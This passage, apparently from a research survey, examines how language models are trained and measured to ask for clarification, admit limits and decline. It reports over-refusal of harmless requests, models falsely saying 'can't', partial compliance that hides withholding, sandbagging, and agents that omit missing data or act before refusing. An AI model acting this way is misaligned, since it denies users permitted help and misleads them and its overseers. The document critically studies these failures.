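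$$D_{\text{answer}} = \{x : \mu \geq \tau\}, \qquad D_{\text{don't know}} = \{x : \mu < \tau,\; \Delta\mu < 0\}$$

where τ is the threshold for counting a question as known. CRaFT keeps the most certain questions from the first set and the least certain from the second. It discards questions that the model gets wrong but starts to get right after the rehearsal.

Of all the questions it initially tended to get wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Llama 3 8B improved on 69% during rehearsal. Labelling all of these questions "I don't know" beforehand would have trained the model to deny knowledge it was about to show. On TriviaQA the figure was only about 12%, so the benefit of this step depends on the questions.

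CRaFT also leaves out questions on which the model scores low on correctness but high on certainty. This reduces contradictory labels, but the model is not directly trained to admit ignorance on the questions where users are most likely to believe its wrong answers.

On MMLU, CRaFT reduced wrong answers but increased refusals, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a remedy for over-refusal. Llama 3 8B originally answered 66.8% of questions correctly and 33.1% wrongly. After training on examples selected by correctness alone, it answered 63.9% correctly and 21.6% wrongly, and refused 14.5%. With CRaFT, it answered 53.3% correctly and 9.6% wrongly, and refused 37.1%. Compared with selection by correctness alone, CRaFT lowered wrong answers by 12 percentage points and correct answers by 10.6.

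CRaFT comes out ahead because of how the researchers score the results. Their Truthful Helpfulness Score simplifies to

$$\text{THS} = c - w \, \frac{c_0}{w_0}$$

where c and w are the shares of correct and wrong answers after training, and c₀ and w₀ the shares before. On MMLU, c₀/w₀ is about 2, so avoiding one wrong answer makes up for losing two correct ones. CRaFT scores 34.0 and selection by correctness 20.4. That weighting may suit a medical assistant, but a user asking trivia questions might prefer the model that answers more of them.

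Across two models and four tests, CRaFT left both fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones than selection by correctness in seven of eight comparisons. It is better described as a way to lose fewer correct answers for each error removed than as a way to make a model refuse less.

### Which behaviour to teach first

Son and colleagues used CRaFT to teach knowledge refusals and *FalseReject* to teach safety. They tried each alone, one after the other in both orders, and the two mixed in a single run. The results for Llama 3 8B were as follows.

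| Training | MMLU correct | School maths correct | Trivia correct | Trivia refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge only | 65.5% | 42.3% | 51.6% | 39.7% | 59.6% |
| Safety only | 57.4% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 32.3% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6% | 35.3% | 42.2% | 49.5% | 74.8% |
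| Both mixed | 55.4% | 52.3% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 16.0% |

Teaching knowledge refusals before safety refusals kept general ability close to the original and lowered wrong answers to trivia from 19.8% to 12.0%. Teaching safety refusals first damaged both general ability and knowledge, and the model refused three quarters of the harmless XSTest prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, correct answers to trivia fell from 68.2% to 67.5% with knowledge first, but to 43.6% with safety first. Qwen2.5 7B lost much less knowledge with safety first, from 45.3% to 41.1%, but it refused 65.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 18.2% with knowledge first.

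Llama did refuse more of AdvBench's harmful prompts after the reverse order (95%) than after the other (69%). But a model that refuses most harmless look-alikes would probably refuse most harmful prompts too. The AdvBench figures are also hard to interpret. Son and colleagues report that the original Llama refused only 21% of these prompts, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues found that it gave unsafe responses to just 0.8% of them. The difference between counting refusals and counting unsafe responses hardly seems enough to explain the gap.

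The Llama model refused 60% of the harmless XSTest prompts after knowledge training alone, but only 12% after safety training alone, so the over-refusal seems to come mainly from the knowledge stage. This doesn't fit well with Son and colleagues' suggestion that safety training suppresses responses in general and knowledge training can then make refusal more selective.

The content of the two stages may also explain the result. *FalseReject* consists of harmless requests with helpful responses, so a model that learns safety second finishes its training on contrast examples. The original version of CRaFT has four "I don't know" examples for every answer. If Son and colleagues kept that ratio, a model that learned knowledge refusals second finished on mostly "I don't know" examples. It might then be better to end training on contrast examples, whatever the subject. Qwen follows the same pattern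 as Llama. Gemma does so less clearly, since it refused 80% of the harmless prompts after safety training alone but only 32% when knowledge training came first.

A developer could distinguish between these explanations by ending the knowledge stage with many answerable questions, or by using ordinary refusals for the safety stage. If training on safety first still did more damage, the order of the subjects itself would matter.

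The models that learned only one kind of refusal provide direct evidence of spillover between safety and uncertainty.

| Model | Trivia refused: before | Trivia refused: after safety only | Harmless XSTest refused: before | Harmless XSTest refused: after knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 32% | 26% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% | 40% | 35% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 42% | 83% | 69% |

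Safety training made all three models refuse more trivia questions. In Llama, the share of wrong answers fell only from 19.8% to 19.2%, so almost all of the increase in refusals came from a drop in correct answers. The model refused more often without getting better at picking out the questions it would get wrong. Training on knowledge refusals made Llama and Qwen refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. Gemma refused fewer, though it had started from a very high rate.

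The spread from safety to trivia is odd if the safety data contained no direct refusals, because the model had no refusal sentence to carry over. The cautious style of the responses may have spread instead. Fine-tuning may also have damaged the model more generally, since it got worse at MMLU and school maths too. Son and colleagues report only one result for each version, which doesn't show how much the figures would vary between runs.

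### A recommended sequence

These results suggest the following sequence for a developer who wants a model to ask, admit limits and decline for the right reasons. None of the studies combined all the steps.

1. Test the model on the training questions, then choose the "I don't know" examples by correctness, certainty and change during rehearsal. Zhu and colleagues tested this on two models, and it reduced errors at a cost in correct answers. A developer who cares more about coverage should include more answerable questions than they did.

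2. Write contrast examples for every reason, with at least one for every ten refusals. The CoCoNot runs support this for the categories taken together, and *FalseReject* supports it for safety. Contrast examples for missing details and missing tools still need tests of their own.

3. Put a token for the reason before each response, and give each reason its own wording. Jain and colleagues tested the tokens but did not compare shared with separate wording after them.

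4. Teach the model to admit ignorance first and to handle dangerous requests second, ending on harmless look-alikes with good answers. Son and colleagues tested this order on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They did not include clarification requests. It seems sensible to teach those in the first stage, along with capability limits, but this is a guess.

5. During the safety stage, keep some examples of asking and admitting limits so that the model does not lose those behaviours. This step is untested, and the poor results of the fully mixed run suggest starting with a small share. Protecting internal features during fine-tuning might help too, but Mahmoud and colleagues tried that only for safety refusals.

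6. Set a threshold for each token after all other training, using labelled requests that the model has not seen. Earlier thresholds may no longer fit, because every stage can change the token probabilities. Jain and colleagues showed that thresholds work after a single round of fine-tuning, but not whether the tokens stay reliable through several stages or through reinforcement learning.

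## Saying "can't" only when it is true

If each reason has its own wording, a model needs wording for when it objects to a request. The usual sentence, "I can't help with that", is better suited to a model that lacks a tool than to one that objects. A model that declines to write the lock-picking tutorial is able to write it, so "can't" misstates the reason.

A model learns the wording of a refusal along with the decision to decline. Supervised fine-tuning on "I can't help with that" makes "can't" more probable after the lock-picking request. A preference label that favours this refusal over the tutorial has the same effect, even if the labeller cared only that the model declined. Both methods teach the model to make a statement about its abilities that is false if taken literally.

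In everyday English, "can't" often means "may not". A bank clerk who says "I can't tell you that" means that they aren't allowed to, and many users will read a chatbot's refusal the same way. "I can't help with that" is therefore ambiguous, while "I don't have that information" is plainly false if the model has it. But the ambiguity still leaves users unsure what to do next. They should add a detail if one is missing, find another way if the model lacks a tool, and usually stop if the refusal is an objection.

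False uses of "can't" also make the true ones less believable. Suppose a model gets 100 requests that need a tool it lacks and 300 that it objects to, and replies "I can't do that" to all of them. Only a quarter of those replies are literally true. A user who has seen the model say "can't" and then comply on a second attempt has little reason to believe it when it truthfully says it can't open a file.

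Training on "can't" might also change what a model says about its abilities in other conversations. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same refusals, changing only the verb, and then ask both copies what they can do. Without that test, the effect is an inference from how easily fixed phrases spread.

### What developers have asked for

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec prescribed this wording. It limited most refusals to one sentence containing an apology and a "brief statement of inability to comply". One of its examples was "I can't help with that". The same rule barred models from preaching or commenting on themselves, so it was probably meant to prevent lectures. But the rule also made claiming inability the standard way to object.

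*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes this rule and tests whether 16 models follow it and other published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each rule had 20 test prompts, and language models judged the responses. The GPT models did well on the refusal rule and most others did poorly. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's rules more closely overall, but many of their refusals were long and contained remarks that could seem judgmental.

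A judge that applies a rule literally can mark down a better response. Another OpenAI rule called for disclaimers and generic advice in emergencies, and the judges failed several responses for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues see a wider risk because developers increasingly use written rules to produce rewards. Under a reward based on the refusal rule, "I won't help with that" could score lower than "I can't help with that".

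On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec built around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is "Be honest and transparent" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Saying "can't" when the model can would conflict with it. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, which leaves models more freedom in how they phrase things.

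The new version also covers unclear requests. According to Mowshowitz, the model should cover every possible meaning of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. Giving both release dates for *Casino Royale* would fit that advice. These are goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

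In a passage from Claude's constitution that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid "deceptively sandbagging its response", which means doing worse work while implying that it is the best Claude can do. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make that clear. If it declines, it "does not need to share its reasons", but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector".

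The sandbagging rule applies to tasks that Claude has decided to help with, so it doesn't settle how to word a refusal. The comparison with a conscientious objector, who refuses to fight on principle, is a better guide. A model that says "I can't" when it could comply is more like a conscript who invents a bad back to avoid the question.

### How models word refusals

Recent models usually give a reason when they refuse, but they rarely claim inability. In August 2026, Li and colleagues reported sending 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models refused 77% of the time. They gave an ethical reason in 70% of these refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited their own rules in 6% and claimed to lack the capability in 1%.

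The 1% includes only refusals in which the model gives inability as its reason, for example by saying that it lacks a tool, so it doesn't measure how often models say "can't". An unexplained "I can't help with that" counts as giving no reason, and "I can't help with that because it would hurt someone" counts as ethical. In one refusal, Claude Sonnet 3.7 said "I cannot and will not provide instructions". Claude Opus 4.6 opened another with "I'm not going to help with this", without claiming to be unable.

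The older models gave reasons least often. Like GPT-4o, the two Llama 3.1 models usually gave none (in 68% of refusals for the larger model and 77% for the smaller). Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. This should make safety refusals easier to tell apart from an apologetic "I don't know". But all the prompts were harmful, so the study does not show how the same models phrase an admission of a real limit.

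Ethical reasons also have a drawback. Li and colleagues draw on research into human refusals, which finds that people who claim inability take responsibility themselves, people who cite a rule shift it to an outside authority, and people who object on moral grounds put it on the person asking. "I can't" is polite partly because it doesn't judge the user. About 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm took a negative stance towards the request, which could add to the shame of someone already in distress.

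Li and colleagues did not ask users how they reacted, so this harm is possible but unconfirmed. Either way, a model can decline without falsely claiming inability or judging the person, for example by saying, "I won't give details about methods, but I can stay and talk about what's going on."

### "Learned incapacity" in one conversation

Some models may claim limits that they apply inconsistently. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a model that analysed other companies freely but said it couldn't judge its own provider without internal documents. It had assessed the market for AI hiring start-ups in Korea without any such documents. When the user pointed this out, the model agreed that it was "an obvious inconsistency".

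Lee calls this selective withholding "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after repeated events they cannot control. The analogy suggests that training gives low rewards for answers on certain subjects until the model tends to claim it can't answer. The evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean with a commercial model that the paper does not name. Lee makes no claim about the cause or about other models.

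Lee considers three other explanations. A keyword filter might block questions that mention the provider, but indirect questions led to similar refusals. The model might lack the information, which is plausible for questions about internal policy but doesn't explain why it speculated about other companies. Training might also have made it cautious about legal or reputational risk. Lee accepts that this could be true alongside learned incapacity, but argues that caution alone doesn't explain why the model expresses it as inability.

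The model's admissions are weak evidence for any of these explanations. The user had repeatedly pointed out contradictions and pressed for explanations, and language models often agree with a user who insists. Lee, who held the conversation, also interpreted the results and translated the excerpts. Refusals became more common later in the conversation, but so did questions about sensitive subjects, so the increase may have nothing to do with the conversation's length.

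The paper also includes a mathematical model, in which the tendency to refuse depends on the gap between the pressure to be cautious, A, and the model's competence, C:

$$P_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(A - C)}}$$

Here β sets how sharply the tendency rises with the gap. The paper extends this formula to cover the model's comments about its own role. Fitting it meant estimating a separate gap for each of the 86 turns from the labels on those same turns. The resulting curve therefore does not test the theory, and Lee presents it as descriptive. A better test would be to request the same analysis of the provider and of similar companies in many separate conversations, using only public documents that the user supplies. A claim of missing information would then be easy to check.

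### What users and reward models prefer

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful. Each participant saw eight exchanges, imagining a harmless motive for the request in four and a malicious one in the other four. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, following five strategies.

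| Strategy | Example or description | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | Worst |
| Refusal with explanation | "I cannot assist with that because" and a reason | In between, slightly better than redirection |
| Redirection | "I can't provide specifics on that topic", then safer resources | In between |
| Partial compliance | General information, with no statement of refusal | Best of the four that held back |
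| Full compliance | A complete, specific answer | Best overall |

The ratings depended most on whether the reply matched the participant's expectations, then on the reply's strategy, and hardly at all on the participant's assigned motive. Partial compliance reduced the negative effect by more than half compared with a direct refusal. Explanations did particularly well on transparency compared with redirection, which supports giving a reason unless there is a good argument against it.

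The examples of all three open refusals used "can't" or "cannot", so the study did not compare "can't" with "won't". Users may have disliked the direct refusal because it was short, gave no reason or offered nothing else.

Partial compliance can be dishonest. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". Participants rated it above a direct refusal on every positive measure, including transparency, although it conceals that the model is holding back. They judged a single reply and could not find out later what was missing. Anthropic's rule against deceptive sandbagging would forbid such a reply if it implied that this was the best the model could do.

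A model could give the same general information and say what it is leaving out. In the lock example, it might explain how a pin tumbler lock works and add that it won't explain how to open one without the key. Users might like this less than the vague version, since the model openly refuses part of the request. But their ratings can't be the only guide, because they also preferred full compliance when they were assigned a malicious motive.

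OpenAI's reward for safe completions multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a vague reply could score as high as one that admits what it has left out, if both seem equally helpful and safe. A developer who wants the model to admit what it has left out therefore needs to score that separately.

Zheng and colleagues also scored all five strategies using five reward models and a GPT-4o judge. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusals. Several reward models ranked the direct refusal first when the prompt stated a malicious motive. Two others ranked full compliance first for a set of harmful-sounding requests, regardless of the motive. Training on some of these scores would encourage models to say "I can't answer that", the reply users liked least.

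Reward models may give partial compliance low scores because they score familiar refusals higher or penalize vague writing, so the low scores do not show that the models can detect concealment. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the scores of an openly incomplete reply and a vague one with the same information.

### Limits that go unmentioned

A model can also fail to mention a real limit. Suppose a user asks for a report on three months of sales, and the file for March is missing. If the model writes the report from the other two files and doesn't say so, the user has no reason to look for a gap. Saying "I couldn't find the March file" would be both true and useful.

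A developer could tell the model to report every obstacle, but the model might then report obstacles only when told to, much as the model Wang and colleagues trained abstained only when its prompt included an instruction.

Training can encourage such omissions if a finished-looking result scores higher than an honest, incomplete one. Let s be the score for a result that reports the gap. Suppose that hiding the gap earns 1 if the grader misses it and −k if the grader finds it, which happens with probability d. Reporting then has the higher expected score when

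$$s > (1-d) - kd, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > \frac{1-s}{1+k}$$

If the honest report scores 0.4 and a discovered omission scores −1, the grader has to catch more than 30% of omissions for honesty to score higher on average. Raising the score for the honest report to 0.7 lowers that threshold to 15%. A developer whose grader misses many gaps can therefore compensate by giving more credit for reporting them.

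Efforts to reduce needless refusals can make the problem worse. Yao and colleagues tested a reward that deducts points for phrases such as "unable to". Such a reward could teach a model to silently skip the part of a task it can't do. The penalty should depend on whether the claimed limit is real, which a grader can check against the model's tools and files.

KIberblick reports that OpenAI, in a section of its new Model Spec on human oversight, asks models to make errors and risks visible. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. A user could reasonably want fewer status messages, but would probably still want to know that a month of sales is missing.

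### Declining without a reason

Some refusals should not include a reason. A malicious user can learn from an exact explanation which detail to change on the next attempt. An explanation can also reveal private information, for example when a model declines to discuss a person because of something in a confidential file. In a conversation about self-harm, a moral explanation may hurt someone who needs help.

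A model may also be wrong about its own reasons. In Lee's conversation, the model described a filter above it as "a layer I can't touch", but the paper offers no evidence that the model could observe how its provider had built the system. Requiring an explanation for every refusal could train models to invent plausible explanations, so "I won't help with this" is safer than a detailed account that nobody can check.

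None of these arguments justifies giving a false reason. If a model replies "I won't help with this," it keeps its reason private, but the user still knows that it is declining and that more information probably won't help. If it falsely replies "I can't open that file," the user wastes time converting the file or looking for another program, and the real reason is no better hidden than if the model had given none.

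Silence still has drawbacks, since the users in the rating study liked unexplained refusals least and some deserve a chance to correct a misunderstanding. Developers can reduce these drawbacks by publishing their general rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes itself as the company's main means of transparency about how its models behave. Developers can also label each training example with the real reason for the refusal, even when the response leaves it out, so that they can still separate objections from limits.

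A true "can't" can also mislead if inability is not the main reason for declining. When a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, "I can't create images" is correct, but it suggests that the model would help if it had an image tool. If the model would decline even with the tool, it should say "I won't create that" first, and only then mention the missing tool, if at all.

### Templates for each kind of response

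The templates below use "can't" only for something the model lacks and "won't" for something it declines to do.

| Situation | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Do you mean X or Y? | Do you mean the 1967 *Casino Royale* or the 2006 one? |
| Unknown fact | I don't know X. You could check Y. | I have no record of a novel called *Starlight Reverie*, so I can't name its author. A library catalogue may list it. |
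| Missing tool | I can't do X here. If you send Y, I can do Z. | I can't open links in this chat. If you paste the article, I'll summarise it. |
| Objection, with a reason | I won't do X, because Y. I can do Z instead. | I won't write a guide to picking a front-door lock, because it could help a burglar. If you're locked out, I can help you find a locksmith. |
| Objection, without a reason | I won't help with X. | I won't help with this request. |
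| Partial help | I'll cover X, but I'm leaving out Y. | I'll explain how the lock works, but I'm leaving out how to open it without a key. |
| Obstacle during a task | I've done X, but I couldn't do Y because of Z. | The report covers January and February. I couldn't find the March file, so March is missing. |

Developers can vary the wording of refusals in training and put the refusal after the explanation. Both changes reduced needless refusals in Kim and Kim's experiments.

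Preference training can directly teach a model which verb to use. For the lock-picking request, a developer could mark "I won't write that guide" as preferred and "I can't write that guide" as rejected. For the link, "I can't open that" would be preferred and "I won't open that" rejected. Both responses in a pair share any words before the verb, so the probability of those words cancels in the DPO loss, and the update concentrates on the choice between "can't" and "won't" and on the words that follow it. Both responses also decline, so the pair adds no direct reward for refusing.

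This proposal still needs testing, and the pairs go out of date just as the labels do. For example, the developer would have to remove the pair about the link once the model had a browser.

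## Measuring each behaviour separately

A developer who has taught a model to ask, admit limits and decline still has to check that it does each at the right time. The most common measure is the refusal rate, the share of responses that are refusals. This rate doesn't show why the model refused, so two models with the same rate can make different mistakes.

Many researchers find refusals by searching responses for typical phrases. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I cannot", "I don't", "I'm not capable" and "an AI language model". It would flag "I don't have any record of that novel" and "I'm not capable of opening links" along with "I can't help with that". It would miss "I won't write that guide", because the list has no "won't". People then reviewed the responses, which can correct such errors, but they could only label each response as refusal or compliance.

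Phrase lists can also flag useful answers. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and then offers advice.

The accuracy of these lists varies. The one in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which includes "I'm unable to", matched the majority human label 80% of the time and flagged more refusals than people did. Weidener and colleagues checked their phrase list on 150 prompts, and it agreed with a panel of three language models on 97.3% of them. All four errors were hedged refusals that the list missed. The prompts were about protein design, and most refusals cited safety or misuse, so the check rarely tested the list on refusals for other reasons.

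Training can also change how many of a model's refusals a phrase list finds. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), phrase matching gave an over-refusal rate of 0.4% for a base model, while Meta's safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 gave 3.2%. Base models don't reliably use the standard phrases. If training changes only the wording of a model's refusals, the model could therefore seem to refuse less often.

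In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated refusals in which the model objects to the request from those in which it cites missing information. They asked five open-weight models harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles in the prompt. When asked about a way to cause fatal car accidents, Microsoft's Phi-4 began its reply with "I'm sorry, but I" and called the subject inappropriate. When the prompt also contained articles about gardening, it began with the same words but said the articles did not cover the subject.

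All five models looked safest when given irrelevant articles, partly because more refusals cited missing information. They accurately answered 0.3% to 3.2% of the harmful questions with irrelevant articles, but 41% to 91% when one of the articles contained the answer. Supplying the answer removes missing information as a reason to refuse, so the remaining refusals are better evidence that a model declined because the question was harmful.

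### Two models with the same refusal rate

The figures in this table are invented. Two models each receive 100 requests of each type, and each cell gives model A's count followed by model B's. The appropriate responses lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

| Request | Answered | Asked | Admitted a limit | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94 / 79 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 19 |
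| Missing detail | 62 / 85 | 30 / 3 | 5 / 2 | 3 / 10 |
| Missing knowledge or tool | 38 / 58 | 2 / 2 | 58 / 5 | 2 / 35 |
| Objectionable | 10 / 10 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 87 / 87 |

If a detector counts the last two columns as refusals, each model refuses 160 of 400 requests, or 40%. The models also respond identically to objectionable requests, so a test using only harmful prompts would not distinguish them.

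Model A responds appropriately to 269 requests and model B to 174. Model A's main fault is guessing. Model B guesses more often, almost never asks a question, declines 19 ordinary requests and objects to 35 that it has no means to fulfil. Spillover from safety training could produce this pattern.

The equal rates also depend on the mix of requests. If ordinary requests made up half of the test and each of the other types made up a sixth, model A would refuse 28% of requests and model B 33%.

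### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Tests of over-refusal cover the top row of the table. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites OR-Bench's finding that safety and over-refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. Models that refused harmful prompts more often generally refused harmless ones more often too, as they would if they differed mainly in how readily they refuse.

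Weidener and colleagues compared 19 models in May 2026 using sets of three protein-design prompts. The task was the same within each set, but the biological risk of the target increased. Refusal rates ran from under 1% to about 95%. They also calculated Youden's J, the share of high-risk prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, but Grok 4.20, which ranked seventh by refusal rate, had the highest J, 0.787.

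A high J does not always indicate good judgement, because even the high-risk prompts in the main test describe legitimate research. The judges also found it harder to agree on the type of refusal than on whether a response was a refusal. All three chose different labels for 257 responses, and in 256 of those they disagreed only about the type of refusal.

Over-refusal tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench usually count a refusal as a mistake only if the request is harmless, so they would miss the refusals that Pattison and colleagues studied. The team tested requests for help breaking rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone without the authority to do so, such as a workplace rule changed retroactively. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused to help in 75.4% of responses, often after acknowledging the problem with the rule. Whether a model should help is a moral judgement,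 though the team kept only cases in which a language model rated the injustice as obvious.

### Questions without a reliable answer

*AbstentionBench* covers the row for missing knowledge and part of the row for missing details. According to *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it has about 35,000 unanswerable questions in six scenarios, and it showed that neither larger models nor written-out reasoning solved the problem. Its judge counts all forms of abstention together, so the score doesn't show which form a model chose.

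A benchmark by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) does record the reason. It is also called *RefusalBench* but is unrelated to the biology benchmark. The researchers took questions that models could answer from a supplied text and edited the question or the text to create one of six problems, including ambiguity, contradiction, missing information and a false premise. For each problem, they made a mild version that a model should still answer and two stronger versions that it should not. Models could either answer or give a code identifying the problem.

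With a single document, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, giving the right code for 73.0% of the questions it should have refused. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones and chose the right reason only 54.1% of the time. Recognising that a question has a problem is therefore a partly separate skill from identifying the problem.

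All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The test gives the model a list of codes, which makes naming a problem easier than it would be in an ordinary conversation. It contains no objectionable requests, so it can't show whether a model would confuse an objection with a lack of information.

### Clarifying questions

A test of clarification has to count the model's clarifying questions as a separate outcome. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of real search queries, and 575 of them were ambiguous. One example is "Who played Annie?", which could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film.

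When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they typically answered more than 95% of the time and rarely asked for clarification. Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt improved their answers but made them ask for clarification even less often. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates may not hold for current models.

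The judge could label a response as both an answer and a question, such as a reply that gives the dates of both *Casino Royale* films and then asks which one the user means.

Counting questions doesn't show whether they were useful. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested coding agents on 750 programming problems, each made unclear in three ways: by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user replied to the agents' questions. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements and needed an average of 1.5 turns for each one it recovered, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

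However, every task in that benchmark is unclear, so an agent that also questions users about clear tasks would score just as well. A full test would include the original problems and count needless questions.

### Agents that should stop

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, can do harm before it writes a reply. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a user's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A text-based refusal detector might count the apology that follows as a correct abstention.

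*AgentAbstain* tests what agents do as well as what they say. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair and stop on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing tool or a conflicting record. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models in the May 2026 study, passing 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have done but held back correctly on only 59% of the others. The average pass rate was 67% when the reason to hold back was a missing necessary tool but 28% when it was conflicting evidence.

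The researchers compared each agent's record of tool calls with its final message on tasks where it should have stopped. Agents stopped and said so in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they took no harmful action but didn't warn the user, and in 19.7% they went ahead without raising a problem. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), the agent refused in its final message, usually after it had already carried out the action.

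The benchmark counts both refusals and clarification requests as abstention, so its scores don't separate two of the behaviours that matter most here. It also focuses on legitimate tasks, so other tests are needed for malicious requests.

*SteerBench-Work* (2026), by contrast, found that agents erred towards caution. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded and went ahead in only 1.0% of those where they should have stopped. Whether agents seem too bold or too cautious evidently depends heavily on the test's tasks.

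### Sensitivity and bias

When a model starts to refuse a larger share of harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two possibilities in yes-or-no judgements.

Suppose a model gives every request an internal score for how dangerous it seems and refuses when the score passes a cut-off. The scores for harmless requests form one bell curve and those for harmful requests form another with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate H, the share of harmful requests refused, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless requests refused:

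$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A lower c means a stronger tendency to refuse.

A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests (its hit rate) and 10% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate) has a sensitivity of about 2.9 and a criterion of −0.18. If those rates rise to 99% and 27%, its sensitivity is still about 2.9, but its criterion falls to −0.86. Out of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, it now refuses 40 more of the harmful ones and 170 more of the harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the harm is severe, but the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

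The same formulas work for abstention, with unanswerable questions in place of harmful requests. The refusal rates of the models that Becker and colleagues trained on original and rewritten data give the following values.

| Unanswerable questions | d′: original data | d′: rewritten data | c: original data | c: rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 1.35 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Invented concepts | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
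| Invented words | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.34 | −0.37 |

Sensitivity fell for false premises, stayed the same for invented concepts and rose slightly for invented words. The criterion fell for all three. Most of the apparent improvement in recognising unanswerable questions therefore came from a greater tendency to refuse.

The finding that models recognise ambiguity also looks weaker in these terms. Several of the models that Su and Cardie tested called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous without extra context. A model that calls 70% of ambiguous questions and 55% of clear ones ambiguous would have a sensitivity of only 0.4. GPT-4 tended to call questions clear. It judged about 90% of clear questions correctly but only 15% to 27% of ambiguous ones, which gives a sensitivity between roughly 0.2 and 0.7. Some of the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it may come from models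 that call most questions ambiguous when given the choice.

In November 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth used sensitivity and the criterion to study system prompts. They wrote 72 prompts in eight families, including some that favoured answering, refusing or asking for clarification, and gave 13 models the same requests under each prompt. Every model leaned further towards refusal under the refusing prompts, where the criterion averaged 0.30, than under the answering prompts, where it averaged 0.55.

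The effect on sensitivity was smaller and less consistent. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured effects with partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. The prompt family had a partial eta squared of 0.29 for the criterion and 0.08 for sensitivity. More specific instructions, including what to do in doubtful cases, lowered the average criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while sensitivity stayed around 2.4. A developer who adds "if unsure, refuse" should therefore expect fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals, but no improvement in how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

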